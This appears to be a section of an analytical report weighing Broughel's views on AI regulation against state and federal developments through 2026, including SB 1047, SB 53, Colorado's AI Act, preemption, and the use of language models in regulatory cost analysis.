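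*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, similarly concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns that enforcement may now become stricter.

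Because so few audits have been published, the total cost has probably been much lower than Broughel feared, but the benefit has been low too. His four-step test helps explain the failure. The city required audits without setting a measurable goal, such as a reduction in the gap between groups, so nobody can say whether the law is working. The result also complicates his argument, because Local Law 144 is mainly a disclosure rule, the kind he considers more flexible than direct controls, and that flexibility let many employers treat themselves as exempt.

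He made a bolder prediction about the European Union's draft AI Act. He thought possible requirements such as having developers summarize the copyrighted material in their training data could prove unworkable and drive leading technology companies out of the EU. The summary requirement took effect for new general-purpose models in August 2025, and the largest American developers still offer their models in the EU.

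### California's two bills on frontier models

*Rules for Robots* mentions in one line that California was considering an AI safety bill. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed that bill in 2023 and followed it in 2024 with SB 1047, a much more detailed bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Broughel does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 1047.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, as well as modified versions that cost more than $10 million. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, include a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

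While the bill was before the legislature, the Assembly committee described these duties as "not onerous", partly because they affected only models above the $100 million threshold. That shows developers could afford to comply, but not that the duties would prevent enough harm to be worth their cost. A $5 million audit that found nothing useful would be a waste even at a company that could easily pay for it.

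When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, one of his reasons resembled Broughel's objection to computing thresholds. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", as GZERO Media reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. His point suggests that a threshold may leave out models the law should cover, whereas Broughel used the lack of evidence to question regulation itself. Newsom also said that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which is hard to reconcile with Broughel's preference for letting risks emerge and dealing with them as needed.

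A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as lighter than SB 1047, with requirements whose details companies can fill in as they work out best practices. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and new liability for harms.

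SB 53 comes much closer to the kind of rule *Rules for Robots* recommends. It relies on disclosure, spares small firms and does not regulate how engineers build models. Its incident reports could also supply the evidence Broughel wants before lawmakers pass a stronger law. Whether SB 53 is worth its cost will depend on whether companies report honestly and the state uses their reports.

### Colorado's AI Act

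Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses that use their systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that this duty goes further than New York City's law, and that the definition of discrimination covers differences in impact as well as treatment. A company can therefore break the law without intending to discriminate.

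Broughel does not appear to have commented publicly on this act either. In 2023 he counted discrimination among the better-substantiated concerns about AI and said existing regulatory tools could deal with many of them. Federal law already forbids hiring practices that put one race or sex at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not an employer uses software. But a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved or how it treated other people, which makes it hard to bring a case. Colorado's requirements for impact assessments and notices address that problem.

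The act's critics focus on its breadth. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours lighter regulation, says the act's definitions could cover basic spreadsheet software. The act exempts spreadsheets unless they make a decision it covers or play a substantial part in one, so the problem is narrower than the center suggests, but a small business could still struggle to tell whether the act applies to it. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill while warning of a "complex compliance regime", and later supported a federal pause on state AI laws, as Westword reported in *Colorado Is Pumping the Brakes on First-of-Its-Kind AI Regulation*.

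Colorado's legislators postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case, its first against a state's AI regulation. On April 27 a federal court suspended enforcement while the case continued and legislators considered changes, according to DarrowEverett's *Patchwork AI Hiring Laws Create Rising Compliance Risks for Employers*. A working group Polis set up had already agreed unanimously on a revised framework. By then the act had been law for almost two years without taking effect, so it offers no evidence about whether a duty of care reduces discrimination.

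### Congress, agencies or the states?

Broughel wants Congress to settle the difficult questions itself. In *Rules for Robots*, he asks it not to pass vague AI safety laws that leave those questions to regulators, because powerful companies with access to an agency can shape its rules to shut out their rivals, which economists call regulatory capture. He also opposed a proposed commission on AI regulation, predicting that it would look for ways to justify its existence.

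He is especially wary of licensing. Research on occupational licensing finds that it often reduces competition and does little for quality, and he expects AI licences to hurt small firms and open-source developers in the same way. He would consider a licensing regime only if its advocates could show a clear path to success, make allowances for those developers, and include an easy way to repeal it, such as an expiry date. These safeguards are sensible, but research on licensing hairdressers and florists is weak evidence about licensing products that could cause a catastrophe. The licensing of aircraft or medicines would be a closer comparison.

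Broughel has said very little about whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI laws. In *Rules for Robots*, he wrote that if Congress did not act, the country could end up with a "patchwork of regulation" by states. The passage presents this as a danger but does not call for federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The same paper says it was not yet clear that federal legislation was warranted and suggests a "wait and see approach", which would leave states free to pass their own laws. A federal ban on state AI laws would avoid both federal regulation and a patchwork, but Broughel does not appear to have taken a position on one.

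His earlier research could support either answer. State RegData, the index he worked on at Mercatus, is useful only if states are free to differ. *Rules for Robots* also lists varying requirements by region as one way to make regulation flexible. But he worries about regulatory accumulation, in which new rules pile up on old ones that nobody repeals, and 50 legislatures can add rules faster than one.

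In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Its supporters wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center in *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection, but also finds lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI.

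Trump tried again that autumn, asking Republicans in Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill or pass it separately (Reason, 2025). When that failed, he signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He singled out Colorado's act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results.

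An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. It could argue that the Constitution stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thinks the best-known state laws on frontier models would probably survive that challenge because they do not favour local companies over out-of-state ones.

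The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $1 million to comply with the first state's AI law, and nine other states then pass their own. The total is $2.8 million if 80% of the work for each new law has already been done, and $10 million if the laws have nothing in common. Even the lower figure is 14% of annual sales for a company that sells $20 million a year, but only 0.28% for one that sells $1 billion. This is a good reason for states to copy one another's definitions and exempt small firms. It also supports a single federal standard, provided it is no worse than the state laws it replaces.

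It does not justify a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the 2025 proposal would have blocked most of those laws without supplying one. It concludes that universal preemption is "likely unnecessary for now" and suggests that Congress begin with national security risks and perhaps transparency, while states experiment in other areas. State experiments would help provide the evidence Broughel demands. New York City has already shown that an audit law can fail when employers decide whether it covers them, and a federal law with the same flaw would have failed nationwide.

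State experiments are less informative about frontier models. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so a California safety rule can change what people in Texas use, and no unaffected state is left for comparison. Customers in other states may also bear part of the cost of a rule they had no vote on. Preemption therefore makes more sense for rules on how companies build and test frontier models than for rules on hiring, where an employer can follow local law in each office, as it already does for wages.

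The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally supports business, reported in August that state and local regulators were speeding up their work on AI in employment. An Illinois law in force since January requires employers who use AI in employment decisions to tell workers, and forbids uses that discriminate. New York City requires both notice and an annual audit, so an employer in both places faces a small version of the patchwork that Broughel predicted.

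Congress had still not overridden these laws in November 2026. That month, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that newly elected members were eager to regulate AI heavily. The president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill they pass. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opportunity for a compromise that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. If the two sides cannot agree, most of the rules will continue to come from the states.

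## How would he use AI to analyse and review regulations?

Broughel does not appear to have published a plan for using AI to write or check regulatory analyses. Nearly all his work on AI is about how governments should regulate it. One example is his June 2024 Forbes column, *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI*, which is listed in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025). The closest he comes to a proposal is advice on how agencies should judge their own AI systems. He has also used a database that relies on software to measure regulation.

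### Judging the government's own AI

In December 2023, Broughel signed the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *OMB Proposed Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, a comment on draft requirements for federal agencies that use AI. Under the draft, agencies would have to appoint chief AI officers and assess and monitor systems that affect people's rights or safety. Broughel wanted the assessments to compare the deaths a system prevents with the deaths its cost causes. He attached a ten-step guide to this analysis that he and Dustin Chambers, a professor at Salisbury University, had written for policies in Wisconsin.

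Agency staff would estimate how many lives a system saves, what it costs after any savings, and how much of that money people would otherwise have invested. They would then divide the cost by the number of lives saved and compare the result with the "value of an induced death", a mortality cutoff like the one in Broughel's work with Viscusi. Finally, they would check whether the answer changes in later years, because the lost investment would have grown.

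Suppose an agency spends a net $60 million on an AI system that helps choose which mines to inspect, and the system prevents one death. That is below Broughel and Viscusi's cutoff of $108.5 million, so the system reduces risk at first. But if people would have invested all the money at 7% and reinvested the returns, the loss passes the cutoff after about nine years. If they would have invested only a quarter and spent the rest, it takes about 21 years. Both figures assume a fixed cutoff, but it would probably rise as people became richer and paid more for safety, so the system would take longer to start increasing risk.

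Broughel calls the inputs "modest", since the agency needs only the costs and the lives saved. For a new AI system, the number of lives saved is hard to estimate. The agency in the example would have to compare the mines the system picked with those its inspectors would have picked, then estimate how many accidents the difference prevented. Many government systems also do harm without killing anyone, for instance by wrongly refusing a person benefits. Broughel acknowledges risks besides death, but his ten steps do not measure them.

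In his comment, Broughel asks more of agencies than of private developers. He wants agencies to demonstrate whether their AI systems are "net risk reducing", whereas for private AI he expects those who favor restrictions to produce the evidence. The difference is defensible, because agencies spend public money and people often cannot refuse to deal with them. He also does not say that an agency must abandon a system that fails the test. He criticizes AI proposals in *Rules for Robots* for lacking an empirical basis, but his own comment cites no trial in which the ten steps improved an agency's decisions about AI.

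### Software that measures rules

Broughel's report *Cutting Red Tape in Pennsylvania* uses State RegData to analyse the state's regulations as of 2022, according to its publisher, the Commonwealth Foundation. State RegData is part of the RegData project, which uses machine learning to measure regulation. Patrick McLaughlin, now at the Hoover Institution, created and leads the project.

In *Regulatory streamlining in Pennsylvania would boost opportunities for state residents*, Broughel (2023) told state senators that they needed holistic reform rather than piecemeal changes. Such a database can help them see where restrictions are most numerous, but someone still has to work out what each rule achieves and what it costs before they can decide which to repeal.

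### Can a language model estimate the cost of a rule?

Under Broughel's four-step test, agencies would compare several alternatives, which takes a lot of staff time. A language model could reduce that time if its estimates were good enough.

The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* compares official estimates of compliance costs with estimates from language models. For one federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours, while three models' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. AEI infers from its comparisons that officials tend to underestimate compliance costs, though it concedes that the models' estimates are imperfect.

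The evidence of underestimation is weak for this rule. Two of the models came within about 16% of the official figure, one below it and one above, so only the third model's estimate suggests a large error. That estimate may have included work that the officials missed, or tasks that the rule did not require. A model's agreement with the official figure would not confirm it either, since that figure or similar ones may have been in the model's training data. Testing the estimates would require recording how long companies actually spend on compliance and comparing that with both forecasts.

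Even a large gap between estimates may not change the decision. At $100 an hour, 333 hours cost $33,300 and 1,140 hours cost $114,000. If the rule's benefits, counted on the same basis, were worth $500,000, they would exceed its costs under either estimate. If they were worth $60,000, the agency would need to know which estimate was more accurate. A cheap model could therefore help find the estimates that need an expert's review, even if nobody trusted it to replace the expert.

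### The critics' objections

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in writing federal rules. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) sets out the group's case and concludes that current AI is not suited to regulatory impact analysis. Skerry argues that models invent information, and that they may also draw on junk science from outside the official record or miss evidence that belongs in it. Checking for these problems, Skerry thinks, would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves.

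She gives no measurements for that claim, and her comparison of AI to predictive text on a smartphone badly understates what models can do in late 2026. Whether the claim holds probably depends on the task. An official can check a cited study by opening it, but may have to repeat the search to find out what a model left out. An agency could settle the question for a particular kind of analysis by giving the same rule to two teams, one with AI and one without, and comparing their hours and errors.

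Skerry also objects that regulation involves value judgments, which she thinks machines cannot make. The choice of discount rate is one such judgment, and a tool could easily hide it. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and brings benefits of $300 million in 30 years. Those benefits are worth about $124 million today at 3%, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test, but only about $39 million at 7%, so it fails. A model that used one rate and reported only whether the rule passed would have made the decision for the agency. Officials can prevent this by choosing the rates themselves and requiring the tool to show the result at each one. Broughel has written at length about how unsettled the choice of rate is, so he would have good reason to insist on that.

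The Administrative Procedure Act also requires agencies to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule, and courts can strike down a rule that is arbitrary. Skerry points out that the duty to disclose extends to computer models. An agency that relied on a model's estimate of 1,140 hours would therefore need to show which tasks took the time and give a reason for believing the figure other than that the model produced it.

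Skerry's most worrying example is the Department of Transportation, which plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." Under his own framework, Broughel could also object, because an agency that can produce a draft in 20 minutes has even less reason to study the problem first.

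Faster analysis could also be used only to remove rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* describes a tool that Virginia's regulatory office has worked on with a start-up. The tool looks for requirements that exceed their authorizing statutes, that the law leaves to the agency's discretion, or that depend on outdated statutes. These are sensible places to look for rules to cut, but a search of legal texts will not show whether a discretionary rule saves lives.

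Even the Cato Institute raises a similar objection to a federal plan to have AI identify rules to eliminate and prepare the paperwork. The plan's targets include the estimated half of all regulations that no statute requires and no agency needs, but it does not mention the benefits of those rules or any impact analysis. Cato warns that this approach will fail because the ban on arbitrary decisions applies to repealing rules as well as making them.

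Broughel does not appear to have answered any of these objections. He complains that agencies design cost-benefit analysis to justify what they already do, and that complaint would apply equally to an AI tool that counted only the savings from repeal.
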